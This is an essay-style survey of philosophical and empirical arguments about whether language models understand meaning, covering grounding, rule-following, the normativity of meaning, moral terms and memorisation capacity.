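More text of the same kind does not help. If the learner also reads "Dax blick", then "blick" could mean "has a trunk" if "dax" is the elephant, or "squeaks" if it is the mouse. Given any interpretation that makes a body of text true, one can swap the objects and adjust the meanings of the other words to match, and every sentence stays true. Hilary Putnam made this permutation argument famous around 1980 as an argument about human language.

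Defenders sometimes reply that most swaps give words bizarre meanings, so a sensible learner would prefer the simplest interpretation. That rules out many readings, but "is smaller than" is no more bizarre than "is bigger than". A more promising reply is that the learner may need very little outside help. If someone tells her that the nouns name these three animals and that "zorp" means "is bigger than", she can work out which noun names which animal. Piantadosi and Hill cite 2021 work by Roma Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples linking words to the world to align their own structure with the world's.

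They also mention programs that learned to translate between two languages without being given any matching words or phrases. This suggests that a real vocabulary has a far more distinctive structure than three nouns in a row. Still, such a program matches words with other words, not with things, and Patel and Pavlick's models did need a few examples. The permutation argument therefore refutes the claim that relations among words fix what the words refer to, but not the claim that a learner who knows those relations needs little more to work out what the words refer to. An externalist would add that the words in the training text already refer to things because of the causal chains behind them.

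### What a learner can recover from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) accept that a system trained on text alone does not have meaning if meaning is a matter of picking out objects in the world. They ask whether it could at least learn the relations between meanings, such as which expressions have the same value.

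The question came from another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system tries to learn what computer programs do by reading only their code. The code does not come with its outputs, but it may include tests. For example, the line "x = 3" may be followed by "assert x == 3", which stops the program with an error if x does not equal 3. Programmers generally expect their assertions to hold, so a reader who sees enough of them could begin to work out what the code means. Ordinary language provides similar evidence. Anyone who reads "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" learns that two descriptions apply to one animal.

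In the mathematical version, an assertion is the answer to a question about two expressions, e and e′, in a context κ. Writing ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of e in that context, the answer is

1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner may ask any finite number of these questions and always gets correct answers, which is more help than any real corpus provides. It must build a representation of each expression from the answers. It succeeds if a second procedure, which cannot ask questions, can always use the context and two representations to tell whether the expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. A learner could emulate arithmetic without knowing that "8" stands for a number, so swapping the objects that the expressions stand for would not affect its success.

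They proved that emulation is possible for every strongly transparent language, meaning one in which each expression has the same value in every context where it can appear. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first "yes" and records that string's position in the list. For both "2+2" and "1+3" it stops at "4", so they get the same number, while "2+3" gets a different one. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the target expression itself.

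Most languages are not strongly transparent. The variable x can be 3 in one program and 7 in another, and "she" refers to different people in different conversations. Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation can be impossible for languages like these. In their example, every program checks whether some number n is less than a constant M. The learner does not know M, which could be any whole number or infinity. Suppose it tries n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000, and the check is true each time. M could be infinite, so that the check is always true, or it could be 1,001, so that the check fails from n = 1,001 onwards. Whenever the learner stops testing, at least two languages still fit all the answers, and its representations will be wrong for one of them.

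The impossibility holds only under a very strict standard. Emulation allows no mistakes in any context, however large the numbers, whereas people often make mistakes and still count as understanding their language. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The example also has little to do with lacking a body or a camera, because a person who knew as little about M would be just as stuck. Real programs, moreover, usually state their constants in the text.

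Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code. One difficulty is that a corpus has many authors who believe different things. Merrill and colleagues show that if the learner is told two expressions are equal whenever at least one author would consider them equal, even infinitely many answers may not determine which expressions are equivalent across the whole corpus.

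### Reading entailment from probabilities

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) reports a more positive result for entailment, using a different clue, namely which sentences people put next to each other. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round.

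Their simplest case involves speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that John is equally likely to have no cats, one, two or three, and that speakers know how many. They have only the two sentences about cats, and at each turn they choose with equal probability between the true sentences and stopping. If John has two or three cats, they have three options each time, so the probability of saying "at least two" and then "at least one" is

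¼ × ⅓ × ⅓ + ¼ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/18.

The probability of saying "at least two" twice is also 1/18. Merrill and colleagues proved that for such speakers, x entails y exactly when saying x and then y is as probable as saying x twice. "At least one" does not entail "at least two". Saying "at least one" and then "at least two" has a probability of 1/18, or about 0.06, but saying "at least one" twice has a probability of about 0.12, because speakers can also say it twice when John has one cat.

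People do not talk like this, so the main theorem uses more realistic speakers, called Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity. They try to be informative without wasting words. If a speaker believes w and has just said x, the probability that she says y next is proportional to

exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)),

where I is the information that y adds for the listener, c(y) is the cost of saying it, and α sets how much information counts. Her listener takes in everything the first time, so she gains nothing by telling him something that already follows from what she has said.

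Write p(x, y) for the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x, stop) for the probability that it consists of x alone. The theorem is that x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop).

If x entails y, then saying y after x adds no information, and neither does stopping, so the choice between them depends only on how much effort each takes. Repeating y after y adds no information either, so the choice between repeating and stopping depends on the same two amounts of effort. The two ratios in the formula must therefore be equal.

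Suppose that out of a million texts, 4,000 consist only of "John has at least two cats", and 200 begin with that sentence followed by "John has at least one cat". The ratio is 200/4,000 = 0.05. Suppose also that 2,000 texts consist only of the "at least one" sentence and 100 begin with it twice, so that this ratio is 100/2,000 = 0.05. The ratios match, so "at least two" entails "at least one". To test the reverse, suppose that 800 texts begin with "at least one" followed by "at least two", and 200 begin with "at least two" twice. The ratios are now 800/2,000 = 0.4 and 200/4,000 = 0.05. They differ because "at least two" adds information to "at least one", so "at least one" does not entail "at least two".

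The proof applies to an ideal model that has learned every probability perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text it would take to approximate those probabilities closely enough by counting sentences. For sentences of four words, they estimated about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. For ten words, the estimate was about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many.

A neural network can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the formula uses p(y, y), the probability of the same sentence occurring twice in a row. People rarely repeat a sentence this way, so a model can be badly wrong about p(y, y) without much effect on its loss. Merrill and colleagues did find the predicted pattern in very simple models they trained on an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances.

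They later published a correction to the theorem. Two sentences that nearly contradict each other can also satisfy the equation, or come very close. A match is therefore evidence of entailment only if one can rule out a near-contradiction.

Another of their theorems drops the assumption that speakers are Gricean. If differences in meaning affect the probability of texts at all, then the ideal probabilities determine the relations between meanings. This makes it hard to claim that the statistics of text contain no information about meaning. But the proof does not show how to extract that information, or whether any computer could.

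### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the formula on real language models, from GPT-2 to the largest version of Llama 2. They used large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, and smaller sets that they built to test particular constructions. For each pair they computed

log [p(x, y) / p(x, stop)] − log [p(y, y) / p(y, stop)].

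In theory this score should be close to zero when x entails y and higher when it does not. On the large collections, the score separated the two groups better than chance and better than a comparison based on sentence length, but entailing pairs tended to have the higher scores, the opposite of the prediction. The models assigned a sentence a higher probability when the previous sentence entailed it. The pattern remained when Merrill and colleagues left out contradictory pairs. On these collections, the reversed test also worked better for models that predicted text better, and for one model it improved during training.

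Some of the smaller sets suggest that a preference for sentences that repeat words from the previous one is unlikely to be the whole explanation. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", though both repeat one name. The reversed test worked for such passive sentences too. But the original test worked better for sentences with "and" and "or", and sentences with numbers mostly followed the original direction. Nobody would have known in advance which version of the test to use for which construction.

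The assumption about speakers is most likely at fault. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences did, while they estimated that Gricean speakers would produce at most about one in 100,000. Many of these redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and many others were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained about a restaurant's oysters in detail and then added that he was fairly disappointed, which readers could already tell.

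Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues adapted the test for speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, and it still worked only in reverse. They think explanations may be responsible, because people often state a conclusion after giving the reasons for it, which makes it easier to take in. But they could not fully explain why some constructions behaved differently, and they acknowledge that the models may misjudge the probabilities.

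The experiment supports the idea that models learn something about entailment from predicting text. It does not confirm the 2022 theorem, whose account of how entailment shows up in text was wrong for most of the material. Scoring above chance is also far from reliably grasping what follows from what. The newest models tested date from 2023, and Merrill and colleagues warn that the theory may fit chatbots less well, since post-training changes the probabilities that a model learned from human writing.

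*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) accepts that text statistics reveal a remarkable amount about linguistic form and even about meaning, but it concentrates on the meaning a speaker intends. A limit on learning intended meaning would be compatible with the positive results about entailment. "It's cold in here" has the same entailments whether the speaker wants someone to close the window or is only describing the room, and the written sentence may not show which she intended.

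## Whether statistics of use can yield correct use

A corpus records what people have written, including their mistakes, and the frequency of an expression does not show whether it is used correctly. Calling a salad a cheeseburger would still be a mistake if many people did it. Critics can therefore object that training teaches a language model how people use words, whereas meaning seems to determine how they ought to use them. On this view, more training text only adds to the record of actual use.

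The best-known version of this problem is about people. Kripke published it in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules.

### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's example. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called quus:

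x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier answers fit this suggestion, since 20 and 30 make 50 on either function. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5 to go on as before. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but asked what fact about her makes it false. She might say that she learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But she has only counted small heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The sceptic even grants her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind. So the puzzle is what makes it true that she meant addition, not how anyone could find out.

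Training data also fail to determine which rule a model has learned. If every sum in the training text uses numbers below 57, a model that computes addition and one that computes quus have the same loss on those sums. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) concludes that success on a finite test, even one with unfamiliar questions, does not show that a model has acquired a rule.

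They also gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero. Of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps.

This falls well short of showing that the models mean something like quus. People also make mistakes when they add long numbers, and each extra digit is another chance to make one. An error rate of about 2% per digit would give Qwen its 90% at five digits and about 48% at 35, not far above its actual score. Llama's collapse is harder to explain this way, because the same reasoning predicts a score of about 25%. Barman and colleagues take such collapses as a sign that a model has learned regularities tied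 to the range of its training examples. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and a better one might do the sums perfectly. Kripke's sceptic would still ask what makes it an adder, just as he asks about people who never make a mistake.

### When the mistake is common

One reply to the sceptic is that the woman means addition because she is disposed to give the sum. This reply is easy to apply to language models, since a trained model is in effect a huge set of dispositions that assigns a probability to every possible next token.

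But people can also be disposed to make mistakes, and if their dispositions fix what they mean, nobody could ever make a systematic mistake. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who never carries when she adds and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means by "plus", she means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

Now suppose that a model's training text includes 19 + 19 many times, and that 80% of the writers answer 38 and 20% forget to carry. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of

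−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

A model that assigns 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to the wrong answer, 28, has an average loss of about 0.93. A model that reproduces the mistake at its usual rate has a lower loss, so pretraining favours it. A real model can do better by using the context, since 28 is more likely in a child's homework than in a textbook. But who tends to write 28 is still a fact about what people write, and something else has to make 28 wrong.

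### The practice of a community

Kripke answered that nothing about the woman considered on her own makes it true that she means addition. Other people say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like failed attempts at the same procedure. They would still say so if she answered 28 to 19 + 19, because they can see that she forgot to carry, but not if she answered 5 to 68 + 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* applies the same idea to colour words: we judge that someone means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do.

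By this test, a chatbot that answers 125 and makes familiar kinds of mistake means addition as much as anyone does. Millière and Buckner report Emma Borg's related view that the words in a model's output get their standard meanings through deference to the linguistic community. That would explain why 28 is a mistake however often the model produces it, since the community's standard answer is 38.

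A person who calls an elm a beech defers to botanists in that she would accept their correction, but it is unclear whether a model defers to anyone. Reto Gubelmann claims that training on human feedback brings models into practices governed by norms. Floridi and colleagues reply that a system can respond to feedback and approximate human usage without taking part in those practices, because people use it as an instrument within them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise distinguishes fitting a pattern from following a rule, which requires a practice where other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

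A chatbot meets much of this requirement if the requirement is taken literally, since raters evaluate its answers and users correct them. Barman and colleagues instead contrast a speaker, whom others hold to a rule as part of an ongoing practice, with a model under test, which faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. This contrast holds for tests but is weaker for a chatbot in conversation, although a correction made there may be lost when the conversation ends unless the developer trains on it.

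A further difficulty with the answer, unrelated to machines, is that a whole community can be wrong. If everybody forgot to carry, two heaps of 19 marbles would still make 38. One can reply that these people would no longer mean addition by "plus". That reply may be acceptable for arithmetic, but a similar one about moral words would be much harder to accept.

### What training selected for

On Mollo and Millière's account, a state is about whatever training selected it to track. This gives a standard of correctness without requiring the model to belong to a community. Millière and Buckner think some theory of this kind is necessary. Experiments can show that an internal state carries information and affects the output, but they cannot by themselves show that the state is ever mistaken.

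What counts as a mistake then depends on the stage of training. Pretraining selects states that predict what writers put next, so a state that produces 28 a fifth of the time is working as it should. If developers then reward the model only for correct sums, they select for 38, and 28 becomes an error. A calculator can determine the reward for arithmetic, but the reward for using a word like "rude" comes from people's opinions, so on this account whatever those people rewarded is the standard for the model's use of the word.

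Kripke's puzzle also applies here, because developers can reward only finitely many sums. Some function like quus fits all of them but differs from addition just beyond the largest. A defender can reply that training selected a mechanism, such as adding column by column and carrying, that would keep giving sums for larger numbers. Simon Blackburn made a similar suggestion about people. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even if nobody will ever take it there, so perhaps a person is disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for her ever to consider.

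Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would still be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such large numbers. She might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess if her brain were the size of the universe, but that does not make her a potential world champion. The objection applies equally to a model, which can only process texts of limited length. Selection explains ordinary mistakes fairly well but does not settle the sceptic's strange cases. Those cases are unsettled for people too, so they give no reason to treat models differently.

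### Speakers who can be held to what they say

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives a more demanding account of what speakers do. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, which brings further commitments and which others may ask the speaker to justify. Speakers keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to say, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its place in this exchange. The view is related to conceptual role semantics, but it concerns the inferences that speakers ought to accept, whether or not they draw them.

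In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) applies similar ideas to language technology. Someone who says "There is a tiger" commits herself to there being a living thing with four legs, and she needs a good reason to think it is a tiger. If the animal turns out to be Tibby, Schlangen's oversized tabby cat, she has to withdraw the claim. Schlangen calls behaviour that matches such norms norm conformance. Norm participation also requires treating the norms as reasons that participants can offer, ask for and dispute.

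Participants can also disagree about which norm applies. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes count as vegetables for tax purposes, although botanically they are fruit. If a model merely matched past usage, its data would contain both norms, and matching that data more accurately would not determine which one applies.

In 2022 Schlangen thought that language systems were capable only of conformance. He asked GPT-3 to describe green, and it answered that green was refreshing and vibrant. When he held up two objects and asked which was green, it repeated the answer. He admitted that this was unfair to a model that could not see. The example is also out of date, since many systems now process images, and chatbots give reasons and withdraw claims when users object. But withdrawing a claim is a sign of participation only if the system does not withdraw every claim that a user questions.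 For example, someone who understands "plus" gives up the answer 28 when a friend points out a missing carry, but keeps the answer 125 when the friend insists on 5.

Schlangen's other reason is that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it says, so the organisation that deploys it must answer for its commitments. This is sensible as a view of responsibility but less convincing as a view of meaning. When a press officer makes a promise on behalf of her company, the company has to keep it, yet she understands what she said. Similarly, nobody holds a two-year-old to her promises, though she can understand some of what she says. A follower of Brandom can answer that the press officer makes commitments of her own elsewhere, and that adults correct the child and expect her to grow into the practice. Schlangen cites a finding that about half of communication attempts by children aged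 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair. A chatbot does differ from both, because it has no comparable life outside the work it is deployed to do. But concluding from this that its words lack meaning requires accepting Brandom's theory.

### Whether meaning is normative at all

The objection from norms also assumes that a word's meaning implies how people ought to use it. The usual argument is that if "green" means green, then it is correct to call something "green" only if it is green, so a speaker ought to call only green things "green". Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), accept the claim about correctness but deny that the obligation follows. On their view, "correct" may just distinguish true uses of a word from false ones, which does not by itself require anyone to speak the truth.

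Anandi Hattiangadi, who later argued jointly with Schoubye that the outputs of language models are meaningless, defended a similar position in her 2007 book *Oughts and Thoughts*. Elugardo's review of the book describes her example of Matilda, who lies by saying "My house is on fire". Matilda applies "on fire" to a house that is not burning, but she means exactly what others mean by it, or her lie would not work. She may have broken a moral rule without breaking a rule about the meaning of "fire". Hattiangadi also points out that nobody can have a duty to call every green thing "green", because there are far too many.

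Defenders of normativity can retreat to the weaker claim that speakers *may* call a thing "green" if and only if it is green. They also distinguish correctness from what makes something correct. A pianist's performance of the Moonlight Sonata is correct because she plays certain notes, but calling it correct says more than that she played them. Glüer and Wikforss answer that this distinction leaves room for an argument that correct use is normative but doesn't supply one.

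Elugardo thinks the lying example can be answered, but he accepts another of Hattiangadi's arguments. People could fulfil a duty to call only tables "table", but that duty would not settle whether the word applies to all tables, so it could not give the word its meaning. He suggests a weaker norm, that competent speakers ought to ensure they apply words only to things the words are true of, and this norm presupposes what the words mean.

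If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right that meaning is not normative, critics cannot complain that the statistics of text contain no "ought". But the sceptic can still ask, without using "ought", what makes 125 the true answer and 5 a false one. Hattiangadi holds that some fact does, although no existing theory has specified it. Her case against language models rests on their lack of intentions, so it does not depend on the normativity of meaning.

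Even if meaning is normative, the objection still needs the premise that norms cannot arise from ordinary facts about use and training. *Going on as one ought* lists Brandom and John McDowell among those who think normativity rules out any reduction of meaning to natural facts. Others, including Allan Gibbard and Ralph Wedgwood, think a normative view of meaning is compatible with a naturalistic one.

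### Words that describe and condemn

All this applies to "plus" and "green" as much as to moral words, but moral words raise further problems. Some moral words are what Bernard Williams called thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once. "Cruel" conveys that someone caused suffering on purpose, or did not mind causing it, and it also condemns them. "Wrong" is thin because it condemns without describing much of what happened, while "painful" only describes. A dentist's drill can be painful without being cruel, and it can be cruel to ignore a lonely relative's letters even though this causes no physical pain.

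Suppose a model could predict as well as anyone when people would call an act cruel, even an act unlike any in its training text. One argument that it would grasp the word comes from McDowell's work on rule-following and ethics in the early 1980s. He doubted that the things people call by a word like "cruel" must share a feature that an outsider could recognise without appreciating the concern behind the word. Someone who had memorised a list of cruel acts but did not see the point of calling them cruel would not know how to continue it, a difficulty like the one about plus and quus. On McDowell's view, people can go on in the same way because they grasp that point. If so, a model that handled new cases well would appear to have some grasp of it.

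Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn moral words from a finite number of examples, so the ordinary facts must contain some pattern, however complicated. A large network might find this pattern without appreciating why cruelty matters. A critic who says this can accept that the model predicts perfectly and still deny that it understands, but she can no longer say that its predictions will fail because it lacks moral insight.

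In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs explain how such predictions could succeed without understanding. People use language to make sense of their lives, and this leaves patterns in what they write. Models capture what Durt and colleagues call the statistical contours of that use, then rearrange the patterns like cuttings in a collage. Readers find the result meaningful because they supply the missing context. In one trial, Durt and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. It replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. This reads like a typical participant's answer, although it doesn't report anyone's actual experience.

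A model could similarly compose a moving condemnation of cruelty from the condemnations in its training text. Durt and colleagues agree that meaning comes from use, but they follow Wittgenstein in counting the activities around the words as part of the use. For "cruel", these include comforting a victim, ending a friendship and voting to convict. Text captures such activities only partly. They add that models tend to reproduce frequent associations, and therefore clichés. One such cliché, the computer that is afraid of being switched off, helped convince a Google engineer that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Durt and colleagues acknowledge that people repeat clichés too.

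Their account shows that passable moral prose is weak evidence of understanding. The account is less decisive about a model that judges unfamiliar cases well, because "rearranging patterns" could mean anything from copying phrases to working out why two acts are alike. We need evidence about a particular model to tell which of these it does.

Predicting what people call cruel is also different from knowing what is cruel. English crowds once enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear, and a model trained only on the writings of people who enjoyed it might predict that they would not call it cruel. Someone who grasps the word can say that the crowds were wrong. The example is also a problem for the appeal to a community's practice, because if agreement settled correct use, the first person to call bear-baiting cruel would have misused the word.

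But text contains the reformers' arguments as well as the crowd's opinions. Reformers could compare baiting a bear with treatment that everyone already called cruel, and a model might learn to make such comparisons about practices that nobody has yet discussed. Making them would be better evidence that the model grasps "cruel" than agreeing with a survey, and researchers can test for this in experiments on moral judgement.

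An observer can understand a community's thick terms, and anticipate new uses of them, without sharing the values they express, as Williams allowed. An anthropologist with no religion can learn when villagers will call an act blasphemous. She has the concept, though she never uses it to condemn anyone. A critic can reply that the anthropologist knows from her own life what it is like to condemn something, and that a model may have no such experience to draw on.

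### Saying "wrong" without caring

Suppose Ines says eating meat is wrong, then orders a steak without any reluctance. Many people would doubt that she meant it. This doubt reflects motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily carries some motivation to act on it, though other motives may be stronger. Elugardo describes the view as the denial of any conceptual gap between normative judgement and motivation.

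An internalist can say that Ines is insincere, or that she is using "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people condemn. The second diagnosis fits a language model well. If the model cares about nothing, its statement that torture is wrong is at best a report that people call torture wrong, even though someone appalled by torture would use the same words.

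It is less clear that models lack motivation than this argument suggests. Post-training affects what a system does as well as what it says, so a chatbot that calls a prank cruel may also refuse to help plan it. If motivation is only a tendency to act in line with one's judgements, such a chatbot has some motivation. If motivation requires desires or feelings, the argument depends on whether models have those, which we cannot learn from internalism.

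Externalists deny that moral judgement necessarily motivates. For example, a severely depressed woman may still believe she ought to visit her mother, yet feel no inclination to go. David Brink defended the possibility of an amoralist, who recognises moral requirements but is indifferent to them. On this view, a moral judgement is a belief, and motivation comes from a separate desire to do what is right, which most people happen to have. A system could then judge that something is wrong without caring, provided it can have beliefs at all.

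Internalists often respond by limiting their claim to people who are practically rational, so that depression is no longer a counterexample. This version is hard to apply to a language model, because we would first have to decide what practical rationality means for a system that may have no aims of its own.

Internalism is a view about sincere moral judgement, and understanding a moral word requires less than that. Someone who is undecided about whether eating meat is wrong understands the question, although she has no moral judgement to motivate her either way. So if internalism is true and models care about nothing, they never sincerely judge anything to be wrong, but they may still understand the word "wrong".

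## The argument that scale is not understanding

The arguments from grounding and from norms apply equally to small and large language models. Another argument is about size. Critics who make it accept that models improve as developers add text, computation and parameters (a network's weights), but deny that this kind of improvement leads to understanding, however long it continues.

### Correlations and causes

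In her 2021 talk, Choi compared relying on larger networks to trying to reach the moon by making the world's tallest building taller. Each new floor brings the builders closer, so they measure steady progress, but no building can reach the moon.

She and her colleagues collected 1.33 million everyday inferences, such as that someone who gets a car repaired will then want to pay the bill, and used them to train a network with about 400 million parameters. Human judges accepted 84.5% of its inferences, compared with 73% for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had learned mostly from web text. GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, scored only 36.6%. In this comparison, a small network with suitable training outperformed a much larger one, but GPT-3 also did twice as well as GPT-2. The moon analogy assumes that such gains will run out before they amount to common sense, and the critic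 has to show that they will.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, write that human understanding seems to rest on concepts, mental models of things and situations that include what causes what. For example, a barometer's falling needle predicts rain well, but someone who knows that low air pressure causes both won't try to end a drought by pushing the needle down. A system that had learned only the correlation would have no reason to expect this to fail. Mitchell and Krakauer compare the growth of understanding to the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, which gave a short causal account of why the planets move as they do.

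Mitchell and Krakauer think size makes the problem worse because a very large model can pick up correlations too subtle for people to notice. The language model BERT came close to human scores on a test about arguments, partly because words such as "not" were clues to the correct answers. They suggest that any test might contain enough clues of this kind for a large model to do almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. They may be right, but a critic who relies on this argument can no longer cite low scores as evidence against understanding while dismissing high ones.

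The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes correlation from explanation. In his view, a system can predict what people will write without explaining anything about language. Millière and Buckner recount that in 1957 he argued that a statistical model might treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, though only the first is grammatical. Modern models are sensitive to grammatical structure, so the example no longer works against them. But a model's preference for the first sentence still doesn't explain what makes it grammatical.

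Chomsky also objected in 2023 that language models could have learned "impossible languages", which no child could acquire. Such a language might form questions by reversing every word of a statement. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply with an experiment in which models compressed correctly related pairs of words better than mismatched ones. That result concerns word meanings and has little bearing on impossible grammars. Chomsky's objection, though, matters more to why human languages are as they are than to whether models understand them, since a person who could learn impossible languages could still understand English.

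### A machine that looks up its answers

Critics who say that models succeed by the wrong means assume that the means matter. Block argued that they do in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He criticized the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so a remark about a frightened father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter standard without a judge, on which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

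His lookup machine would meet even this standard. Its programmers would list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always talks sensibly. When a user types a remark, the machine would search for a conversation that begins with it and print the next line. When the user answers, it would search for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would have a good reply to everything, including jokes nobody had made before. Yet it would only be searching a list, and any intelligence its replies showed would belong to the people who compiled the list.

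If Block is right, two systems could behave alike in every possible circumstance although only one of them was intelligent, so behaviour alone would never prove intelligence. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, do not count as intelligent. A machine could still be intelligent without working like a human brain. Block imagined Martians who behave as we do but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

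No such list could exist in practice. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a single remark of 20 tokens, or about fifteen English words. The number of possible strings is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴,

while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. If only 20 tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, sensible remarks, and an hour's conversation contains hundreds of remarks.

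Block's argument only requires his machine to be possible in principle, so the arithmetic does not refute it. Still, the arithmetic limits what a critic can say about real systems, because a physical machine that replies sensibly to a wide range of new remarks must be doing something other than looking up its replies.

### How much a model can store

Language models do store a good deal of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings. The strings contained no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per string, to specify. As the models were given more strings, the amount they memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6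 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

Chatbots are far larger than the models in this experiment. If the same rate held for a model with 8 billion parameters, 400 times as many as the largest model tested, it could store about 29 billion bits. That is enough for 92 million random strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, out of 10⁹⁴ possible strings. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token of training text, so it could have stored only a small fraction of that text.

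Other measurements give different rates. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the figure at about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits based on earlier work. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random strings on another family of models and found only about 0.8 bits. These differences matter little compared with a shortfall of 86 orders of magnitude.

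Even a small fraction of the training text can contain a lot of knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. A critic can reasonably suspect that a model has stored the answer to a well-known riddle or a popular exam question. The measurements rule out lookup as a general explanation of how models talk, but a model may still have looked up a particular answer.

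Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after removing duplicates. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual passages and became better at predicting new ones. Models trained on the largest collections completed passages from their training text hardly more often than passages they had never seen. A model can therefore reproduce a sentence word for word without having stored it. However, text on the web contains many duplicates, and large models memorise some passages verbatim.

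### Storing, interpolating and learning a rule

Suppose a model correctly answers that ice cream will melt in a hot car. It may have memorized that statement. It may have interpolated, which means treating a new case like similar cases in the training text. It would then probably be right about gelato on a sunny windowsill too. Or it may have learned the rule that a solid melts when it gets warmer than its melting point.

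A question about an invented substance can help distinguish a model that has learned a rule from one that interpolates between examples. If velm melts at −10 °C and someone leaves a block of it in snow at −2 °C, the rule that solids melt above their melting point implies that the velm will melt, whereas most writing about snow suggests that it will stay frozen. A model that only stores answers is easier to detect, because it should fail even an easy question written after its training ended. An interpolating model should do well on cases close to its examples and worse on those further away. A model that has learned the rule may make occasional mistakes, but they should not become more frequent just because a case looks unfamiliar.

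It is hard to say what counts as far from the training data. The velm question is unlike most sentences about snow but quite like a school exercise about melting points. If a critic calls every success interpolation without saying beforehand which cases would be too distant, no result could refute the claim.

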